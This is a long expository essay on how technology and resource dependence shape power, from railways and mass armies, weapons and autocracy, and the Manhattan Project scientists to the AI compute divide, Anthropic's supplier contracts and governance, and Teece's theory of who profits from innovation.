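In 1859 France became the first country to use railways in a major way in combat. After that year, army size rose by an estimated 2 million soldiers, and the share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, rose by 2.1 percentage points. After about 1970, by which time cruise missiles had become practical, army size fell by an estimated 1.2 million soldiers and the share under arms fell by 2.0 points. Many scholars believe that the nationalism of the French Revolution created the mass army, but the estimated change after the Revolution began in 1789 was a fall of 24,000 soldiers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

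Before railways, countries could not have fed an army of millions. In an analysis that included each country's length of railway track and whether it had cruise missiles, every extra thousand kilometres of track went with about 44,000 more soldiers. Taking track into account removed most of the jump in army size after 1859, as one would expect if railways had caused it, and about half the jump in the share of the population in the army.

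Onorato and his co-authors think it unlikely that the desire for larger armies led governments to build railways, rather than railways making armies larger, because governments that feared war tended to nationalise their railways and then add less new track. They also compared the British army with the navy, which did not need trains to move its ships. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of soldiers grew by 1,231 per cent and the number of sailors by a little over 150 per cent. The finding on cruise missiles is much weaker, because it disappears when the two world wars are excluded and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

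The railway result complicates Orwell's history. Cheap muskets had been available for generations, but even revolutionary France's army of about 732,000 soldiers in 1794 was only about twice the size of the country's earlier peak in the 1740s. Armies of millions came only after states and companies had paid for expensive railways. So cheap weapons made ordinary people important to their rulers only in combination with costly infrastructure that those people didn't control.

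The study measures armies rather than democracy, so connecting it with the rule takes a further step. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni provide one in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that when rulers began to need mass armies, they adopted policies to make their populations more alike. They also provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting. Those last two changes benefit ordinary people, but a ruler can make them without giving up any power. Japan adopted universal conscription in 1873 and Russia in 1874, when neither was a democracy, while Britain and the United States waited until the First World War. In the study's regressions, however, democracies put a larger share of their people under arms, by a little over one percentage point.

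### Rulers' weapons and popular protest

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested more directly whether weapons protect rulers from their subjects. For the years 1820 to 2010, they recorded when each independent state adopted each of 29 weapons, from the flintlock musket to the combat helicopter, and scored each state by how many it had. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because a ruler who expects a revolt may buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each state's score from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby ones.

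The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* reports that the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the autocracies with the most advanced weapons than in those with the least advanced. An extra 1.3 per cent chance every year adds up to about one in three over thirty years. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the analysis with less weight on older weapons, and again leaving out one country, decade or region at a time, and the main results largely held. The method assumes that other countries' weapons affect a state's politics only through that state's own weapons, and one of Sen, Maitra and Cameron's checks cast some doubt on this.

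In newer data, the difference is clearest when people protest. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) divides autocracies at the median level of arms technology, after adjusting for income. In the less advanced half, the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation one year later by 15 percentage points. In the more advanced half, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

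This agrees with Orwell that weapons can tip the balance between a government and a crowd. But the score measures how advanced the weapons are, and lower prices can strengthen rulers, contrary to what Orwell expected. Wingender told the university that weapons have become more cost-efficient and have spread to poor countries, where they give rulers very strong means of repression. Even when a tank or helicopter becomes cheap for a government, most protesters still can't afford one, and the government can stop them from buying it anyway.

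Advanced weapons also do not protect rulers from the people who operate them. In the 2023 study, these weapons made every kind of regime change except military coups less likely.

### Cheap rifles and cheap drones

Cheap weapons spread further than expensive ones. Prussia used breech-loading rifles, which fired three to five times as fast as muzzle-loaders, to defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 all but a few independent states had adopted the rifles. Early tanks and the first jet fighters had still not reached every state fifty years after their introduction, and Hariri and Wingender think cost is surely one reason.

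But European states conquered most of Africa in the age of the cheap rifle. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, as Orwell's rule would predict. Many other African states had guns too and lost, because the invaders had newer ones, more ammunition and machine guns, and could recruit local soldiers to use them. Hariri and Wingender note that scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason why a few European countries came to dominate the world. In their data on 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, the attacker won 89 per cent of the time if it had more advanced weapons than its target, and 50 per cent if it had less advanced ones. Part of that gap reflects the attacker's greater population and industry. Orwell's condition that there be no answer to the weapon matters a great deal in these cases, because a rifle stops favouring the weaker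 side once its opponent has something better.

Small drones are the nearest current equivalent of the rifle. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 of them from trucks it had smuggled into Russia and damaged or destroyed long-range bombers at several airfields, including some of types that can carry nuclear weapons. A cheap weapon did give "claws to the weak" here, but the weak side was a state whose intelligence service had prepared the attack for about eighteen months.

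Insurgents also use drones. In Myanmar, resistance groups dropped explosives from modified commercial drones and helped drive the army out of large areas in late 2023. The army responded with jamming equipment and large numbers of Chinese-made drones, and in 2025 it took back several towns. Russia has built up to much larger numbers, launching about 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night in September 2025, according to the Ukrainian air force. A rebel group can afford a single drone, but launching hundreds night after night takes factories, imported electronics and trained crews.

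## Why researchers depend on those who supply money and equipment

The factories and crews behind a large drone campaign cost money, and so does the equipment that researchers need to invent things. Whoever supplies it can usually attach conditions. The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave the simplest account of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962):

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

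Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B depends more on A the more B wants something A can provide, and less the easier it is for B to get it elsewhere. A physicist who needs uranium that only the army owns depends heavily on the army. But the army also depends on the physicist if it badly wants a bomb and can't find anyone else to design one. Each then has some power over the other, and the one who depends less has the advantage in a dispute.

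The weaker party can improve its position in four ways. It can learn to do without the resource, find other suppliers, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others like itself so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. For example, physicists could switch to cheaper experiments, find a second patron, become better at designing bombs, or jointly refuse to work.

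Emerson's principle would be true by definition if we inferred dependence from who gets their way. Karen Cook and Emerson avoided this in an experiment published in 1978, *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, by having people bargain in small networks where some positions had better alternative partners than others. People in the better positions gained more, even though they did not know they had an advantage. Under some conditions, loyalty to particular partners or a concern for fairness reduced the advantage.

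Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar ideas to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, when few others can provide it, and when the supplier can decide who gets it and how they use it. A resource's importance depends partly on how much of it the organisation uses and partly on whether work can continue without it. A laboratory may spend very little on a rare isotope and still have to close if deliveries stop.

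An organisation can reduce its dependence by stockpiling, finding a second supplier, signing a long contract, buying the supplier or giving it a seat on the board. Most of these remedies have drawbacks. A long contract, for instance, limits the supplier's freedom to refuse but also obliges the buyer to keep paying. The stronger side may also be unwilling to cooperate. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikolaj Piskorski studied mergers between American industries from 1985 to 2000 and found that companies merged more often when they depended heavily on each other, but less often when one depended much more on the other.

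Researchers can have power of their own under this theory. In a study of the University of Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer (1974) found that the departments that brought in the most outside grants and contracts had the most power. A department's national prestige was almost as closely linked to its power.

### The scientists and the bomb

In the Manhattan Project, the government supplied almost everything except the knowledge, including the plants that accounted for most of the spending. It also decided who could enter the laboratories and whom they could talk to.

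Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government first provided $6,000 in response. By 1945 the American bomb project had spent well over a billion dollars, and Szilard, who worked at its Chicago laboratory, could not get an appointment with the president. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unimpressed.

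A committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report on 11 June 1945. The committee's chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck, had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the bomb. The Franck Report asked the government to demonstrate the weapon before United Nations representatives, in a desert or on a barren island, instead of attacking Japan without warning. It argued that other countries would soon be able to build bombs, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust the United States needed for an international agreement to control them.

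Franck took the report to Washington with Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago work. An official told them the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town, so they left it with his staff. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory body, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It asked its scientific panel, made up of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, about a demonstration. The four replied on 16 June that they could not propose one likely to end the war, and the committee kept to its recommendation.

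Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. Its final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures including his own. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Szilard sent it through official channels. Compton passed it to an army colonel, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves did not send it on to Stimson's office until 1 August. The order to drop the bombs had gone out on 25 July, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

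Resource dependence explains part of this well. The objections came mostly from scientists in Chicago, whose main job had been to design the reactors that made plutonium. Those reactors were already running at Hanford, so by the summer of 1945 the army needed the Chicago scientists much less than it had two years earlier. Franck had negotiated his condition while the project was still recruiting, and he obtained a hearing. The work could also continue when an individual left, as it did after Joseph Rotblat quit Los Alamos in late 1944 on learning that Germany was not close to a bomb.

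But the scientists wanted different things, so the episode does not clearly show how much power they had. In July 1945 Compton had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled. The largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and the rest preferred not to use it in the war. The government could find eminent physicists to support almost any of these options.

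The scientists did have some influence. They had persuaded the government to start the project, and the four on the panel were consulted about the most important decision, although their advice agreed with what the committee had already decided. In 1946, lobbying by scientists helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic research, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. Their scarce expertise gave them access and credibility, which mattered most when politicians were undecided.

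Scientists' advice mattered less when politicians had made up their minds. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Other prominent physicists, including Lawrence and Edward Teller, supported one, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. He was still an expert physicist, but he could not serve as an official adviser without access to secrets that the government controlled.

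### The compute divide

Academic AI researchers depend on others for compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) used keywords to identify deep learning papers at ten leading AI conferences and examined who wrote them. Companies' share of these papers had grown steadily, and faster after 2012, when deep learning took off. Large technology companies seemed to account for most of the increase.

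*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) compares the amounts of compute used by research teams from industry, universities or both. Universities had once dominated the development of significant models. From 2017, teams made up only of industry researchers dominated large-scale training, and by 2022 they accounted for about 81 per cent of it. One academic project got time on the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

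University researchers lag behind companies in building large models mainly because AI chips are expensive to buy or rent. Team size matters too, because large models take many engineers and doctoral students usually work alone or in small groups. The gap may have been smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence received unusually generous funding and compute. This fits resource dependence theory, because Chinese researchers could also turn to the state for support.

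Those figures are out of date, and industry has pulled further ahead. Stanford University's AI Index (2025) attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. "Notable" is a looser category than "large-scale", so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. It bases the estimate on the electricity that the company's data centres can draw. In early 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s, then among the largest at any university. OpenAI's estimated capacity was about 2,800 times as large. Texas has expanded since, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record capacity of a single data centre has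 doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that many academics have responded by working with models that companies have trained and released. This greatly reduces the compute they need, but it makes them depend on which models the companies choose to release. This dependence most limits research that the companies might not welcome, such as independent scrutiny of their most influential systems.

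### Why better ideas still need compute

The cost of training might matter less if progress came mainly from better algorithms. Anthropic published evidence for this on 4 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Yet in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

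These claims are compatible, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and computers run the tests. Without compute, researchers cannot find out which ideas work, and without researchers the computers have nothing worth running. A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, puts this in numbers:

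software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If a supplier halves research compute, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73 per cent, of its former speed, and a developer would need about 76 per cent more labour to make up the difference.

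The exponents are assumptions, and the formula probably makes substitution look too easy, because it implies that enough extra labour can replace almost any amount of lost compute. The loss would be worse if some experiments have to be large to be informative. Even so, the formula indicates that AI researchers will not end a developer's dependence on its suppliers, because they make compute more valuable by producing more ideas to test. Tadepalli makes a similar point about the past. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought to make use of that help.

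### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Commercial AI developers are on the rich side of the compute divide, but they rent much of their equipment. Anthropic's rental terms became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. American law requires companies to disclose their important contracts and risks before doing so. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned in the first six months of 2025. In the same months of 2026 they took 55 per cent of its revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion for the half-year, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

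Anthropic has promised its three big cloud suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing in November put the total at $276.2 billion. The suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, lend to it or depend on it as a customer.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | The supplier's own interest in Anthropic |
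|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 13.4% of the stock; up to $10 billion more in conditional financing |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 14.6% of the stock; up to $15 billion more as new capacity arrives |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owns shares |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end the deals early | Reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic |
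| Broadcom | Rent on chips | About $1 billion of stock bought in November; up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent |

Anthropic's commitments of every kind came to about $895.4 billion in its amended filing. Anthropic is not certain to owe all of this, because $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that someone can terminate, or that will begin only if a supplier obtains financing, buildings or permits (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). According to the filing, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if lenders turn Anthropic's suppliers down. The amount of compute Anthropic gets can therefore depend on a bank it has never dealt with.

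The Broadcom loans tie Anthropic to a single supplier especially closely. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and accepts notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the quarterly rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that interest is added to the debt each quarter, at 9 per cent a year or 13 per cent on notes issued during a period of breach. At 9 per cent a debt doubles in a little under eight years, and at 13 per cent in about five and a half.

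Google's and Amazon's money comes with conditions too. Google can postpone some of its financing if Anthropic's revenue falls short of a target, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to need it. Amazon provides its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for using its computing capacity. Both suppliers gave themselves the discretion that Pfeffer and Salancik associated with power.

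Anthropic's least secure compute comes from SpaceX, which develops competing AI models. From early 2027, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that SpaceX had requested the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending. It did not name the provider. Short-term compute costs more per unit, so it made up less than half of the capacity, but losing that much at three months' notice would still harm the company.

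Cutting Anthropic off would hurt SpaceX as well. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. A break would also reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) put at about $74 billion in April, on investments of around $8 billion. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic and each of these suppliers have considerable power over each other.

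Anthropic has also done most of what resource dependence theory recommends. It buys from several rival suppliers, uses several kinds of chip and has long contracts. But the contracts have moved some of the risk onto Anthropic, because it cannot make its own customers stay. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

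### Founders' votes and suppliers' refusals

None of these suppliers controls Anthropic through its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters and no right to profits. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, so even together they cannot outvote the founders. The strategic partners hold mainly Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but generally gain a general vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

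The founders' share gives them control of three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company in practice for as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

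Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside it. All seven accepted shares without votes, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One might expect companies with that much money and equipment to insist on votes. Perhaps they couldn't get them because investors were competing to buy in, or they thought their contracts protected them well enough.

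The founders and the trust can use their votes to decide what Anthropic does with its resources, such as whether to delay a model or turn down a customer. They cannot use them to make Google sell Anthropic more chips after the present contracts run out, or to make Broadcom lend on the same terms. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage when Anthropic needs new capacity, which is often the case for a company that wants to grow quickly. Zinner rightly adds that contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public example so far.

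On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the right to do so. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and provided its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

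The employees mattered at least as much to this outcome as Microsoft and its computers. Microsoft wanted them because few people could do their work, and they could threaten to leave because Microsoft had the equipment they would need. The scientists at Los Alamos had no comparable employer to go to. The directors kept their votes throughout, but they risked governing a company with almost no staff.

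In 2025, investors pressed OpenAI more directly to change its structure. The Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but disclosed that it could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26 per cent of the stock and Microsoft about 27 per cent. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

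The foundation still kept the right to appoint the company's directors after the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, so SoftBank's condition did not give investors control. Formal control can survive pressure from financiers when the law protects it, even if they get a structure that suits them better.

Anthropic is better placed to resist a lender than OpenAI was in 2025. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it already had $131 billion on hand, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If a lender refused it money in 2027, this would probably slow its expansion without threatening its survival, provided its customers kept paying. A refusal by several compute suppliers at once would be much harder to withstand, because cash is little use to a developer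 if nobody will sell it computing capacity.

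## Who profits from an invention

A company that depends on others to make, sell or run its invention usually has to share the profit with them. In a 1986 article, the American economist David Teece worked out when the inventor gets most of the profit and when an imitator or a supplier does. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, lists companies that were first to market and lost. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Teece explains such cases by how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a design, and what else a seller needs to make money from the invention.

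### Copying, design and complementary assets

Teece calls appropriability "tight" when a technology is relatively easy to protect, which he regards as the exception, and "loose" when it is almost impossible to protect. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is tight because the company can sell the drink without revealing the recipe. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within given limits, is loose because anyone who reads it can use it. Patents protect new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but competitors can design around many others at modest cost, and infringement is often hard to prove. Copying is also slower when the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can pass it on only by demonstrating it.

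In a young industry, companies compete with very different designs. After much trial and error, one design usually becomes dominant, as the Ford Model T and the Douglas DC-3 airliner did. Competition then shifts to price, so large factories and specialised equipment matter more. An imitator who improves the product before a dominant design emerges may end up with the standard design, while the inventor is stuck with an obsolete one. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws, and the company never recovered its lead. This pattern fits mass markets better than small ones, where several designs can coexist.

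Complementary assets are the factories, distribution, equipment and services an invention needs before it is of use. Teece divides them by who depends on whom:

- *Generic* assets serve many purposes. A running-shoe factory can use mostly ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
- *Specialised* assets involve dependence in one direction. Either the invention needs the asset or the asset needs the invention.
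- *Cospecialised* assets and the invention need each other. Mazda's rotary engine required special repair shops, and those shops had little to do without the engine.

### Four questions that predict who gains

Teece's flow chart and table of outcomes reduce to a short procedure.

1. *Can others copy the invention?* If they can't, the inventor usually gains, because there is time to correct a bad design and to buy or build whatever the business lacks. The main exception is an inventor who needs something that one party has locked up, such as access to a country whose government keeps foreign sellers out.
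2. *If others can copy it, has a dominant design emerged?* Until then, the advantage lies with companies that can afford to try several designs and are close enough to their customers to learn from them. An inventor who commits early to one expensive design will probably lose.
3. *Once the design has settled, does the business need specialised or cospecialised assets?* If generic ones are enough, the cheapest manufacturers win the sales, and competition among them passes most of the gain to customers.
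4. *Who controls the specialised assets?* An inventor who already has them can keep much of the profit, and so can an imitator who has them or can build them faster. If a third party has a monopoly on them, it could conceivably take all of it.

EMI, a British records and electronics company, invented the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional pictures of the body. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield scanned a pig's brain in the late 1960s, and EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. The company lost its market leadership within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

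Competitors could copy the scanner by taking one apart. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and EMI continued to receive royalties, but the patents did not keep rivals out. The design could still be improved when General Electric and another American company, Technicare, began work on their own versions. The scanner was also far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so customers needed extensive training and servicing. General Electric and Technicare could provide both and had good reputations with hospitals, while EMI lacked these assets and was slow to see that it needed them. The procedure therefore predicts that the imitators should win. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, Technicare led the market by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook it. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

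Teece developed the framework with cases like this in mind, so its fit here is not an independent test. EMI was also unlucky, because from 1977 American hospitals needed government approval for such expensive purchases, which severely reduced the market. But that rule also applied to General Electric, so it does not explain why General Electric ended up ahead. Teece thinks EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens, but he also warns that a partner who owns the right assets may learn the technology and become a competitor. Siemens would have been well placed to do that.

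The IBM PC of 1981 succeeded with ordinary technology and excellent complementary assets. IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published enough technical information for other companies to supply about 3,000 hardware and software products by mid-1983. This openness also helped competitors make compatible machines. Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the processor to both IBM and its imitators, eventually profited more from the PC than IBM did.

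### Universal Oil Products and the secret catalyst

Universal Oil Products, a research company, developed processes for refining petroleum and profited by licensing them to refineries it did not own. Patents on such processes are fairly easy to enforce, and the plants are not highly specialised to one inventor's process, so an inventor can choose among many licensees without depending on any of them.

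Inventors in the petrochemical industry often have a further means of control. Most petrochemical processes use a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the inventor can keep secret how it is made. Licensees may have to promise not to analyse it. Breaking the promise gains them little, because the catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, and analysis does not reveal how to produce that structure. A licensee who violates the contract can lose its supply of the catalyst and may have to close the plant. The catalyst works much like the spoiling powder in the hypothetical case of the inventor and the ruler, because the customer owns everything else but depends on the inventor to renew it.

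### How much innovators keep

Teece's framework predicts who gains from an innovation but not how much. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from innovation between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what innovators earn beyond a normal return on their investment and risk. In Nordhaus's model, innovators at first keep a share α of the cost saving. That share then shrinks by a rate λ each year as patents expire, rivals copy the invention and better products appear. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the extra profit as a proportion of costs is:

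profit margin = αh / (λ − h)

Nordhaus used official data on American nonfarm businesses to estimate how much profit margins rose when productivity grew faster. He assumed that innovators' extra profits erode by 20 per cent a year (λ), in line with patent renewal rates. Eight versions of the calculation put the share of an innovation's gains that innovators initially capture (α) between 5.9 and 10.4 per cent, and he took about 7 per cent as his central figure.

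Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year. At 7 per cent, the innovator initially earns $7 a year from it. After five years of depreciation this has fallen to about $2.60, and after ten years to less than $1, although society still saves the full $100. To compare the two streams over all future years, Nordhaus assumed a discount rate r of 10 per cent and economic growth g of 3 per cent. He does not print the formula for this last step, but the simplest one is:

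innovators' share = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ)

The fraction is 0.07 / 0.27, or about 0.26, so depreciation removes roughly three-quarters of the initial share. With α at 7 per cent, the result is 1.8 per cent, and with α at 8.3 per cent, the average of Nordhaus's eight estimates, it is 2.2 per cent. His own results ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent under different assumptions.

Nordhaus acknowledges several weaknesses. He had to assume the rate of depreciation, and published estimates for research spending range from 10 to 25 per cent a year. Assuming faster depreciation also raises the estimate of the initial share, which partly offsets the effect on the result. A more serious problem is that profits and productivity both rise in booms, whether or not innovators are keeping more of their gains. When Nordhaus tried to estimate how margins change from year to year, he got nonsensical results,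 including negative depreciation, which he blamed on the business cycle. The same problem could distort the estimates he kept. Ten-year averages, which should smooth out much of the cycle, gave somewhat higher values of α, between 9.1 and 10.4 per cent. Inventions also cross borders, so American productivity partly reflects foreign ideas, and he could not tell which way this biased the result.

A company that brings a successful product to market may keep much more than 2.2 per cent of the gains from it, because that figure compares a narrow measure of profits with a broad measure of gains. The gains include some that nobody could have sold, such as those from better public weather forecasts. The profits leave out the normal return on research, and engineers' salaries count as costs. Drug companies appear to keep a substantial fraction of the gains from their products, whereas rapid productivity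 growth in farming did not make farmers or equipment manufacturers correspondingly profitable.

### Inventions with many uses

Inventors of technologies with many uses find it especially hard to keep the gains. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) discusses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and a larger group of "enabling technologies" that also improve over time and lead to further inventions but may not affect the whole economy. He considers AI an enabling technology that might eventually become a general-purpose one.

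The British firm Pilkington introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75 per cent compared with the older plate-glass method. Pilkington had strong patents, yet it licensed the process for only 6 per cent of revenue, because manufacturers knew that a family firm could not build glass factories all over the world. AT&T, whose laboratories developed the transistor, licensed it widely for almost nothing. AT&T bought a lot of telephone equipment and apparently expected competition among its licensees to make that equipment cheaper. Cheaper equipment brought it no income from the transistor's many uses outside telecommunications.

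The more industries can use an invention, the less likely one company is to own the complementary assets in all of them. Without those assets, the company cannot credibly threaten to enter a licensee's business, so it has to accept a lower price for the license. Teece mentions that an inventor can also profit by buying assets that the invention will make more valuable, an idea the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out from the case of Eli Whitney. Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent his profits from it on lawsuits against infringers. He could foresee that the machine would make cotton cheaper and cotton land more valuable, so he might have done better by buying land.

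### How AI revenue and profit divide

In 2026 the companies that design and make AI chips have been far more profitable than the best-known companies that develop AI models.

| Role | Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion operating profit | 67% |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC, July to September | $46.7 billion | About $23.9 billion after tax | 51% |
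| Cloud owner | Amazon Web Services, July to September | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion operating profit | 39% |
| AI developer | Anthropic, January to June | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion adjusted operating profit | 10% |
| AI developer | OpenAI, July to September | $10 billion | $10.9 billion operating loss | −109% |

Nvidia earned 93 per cent of its revenue from data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures more than 90 per cent of AI chips, according to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, but it also sells chips for phones and other products. The table shows TSMC's after-tax profit, taken from Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026), so its operating margin was higher.

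Amazon's cloud business makes a large profit too, but its accounts spread the cost of data centres over several years. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon as a whole paid out $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over twelve months, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure.

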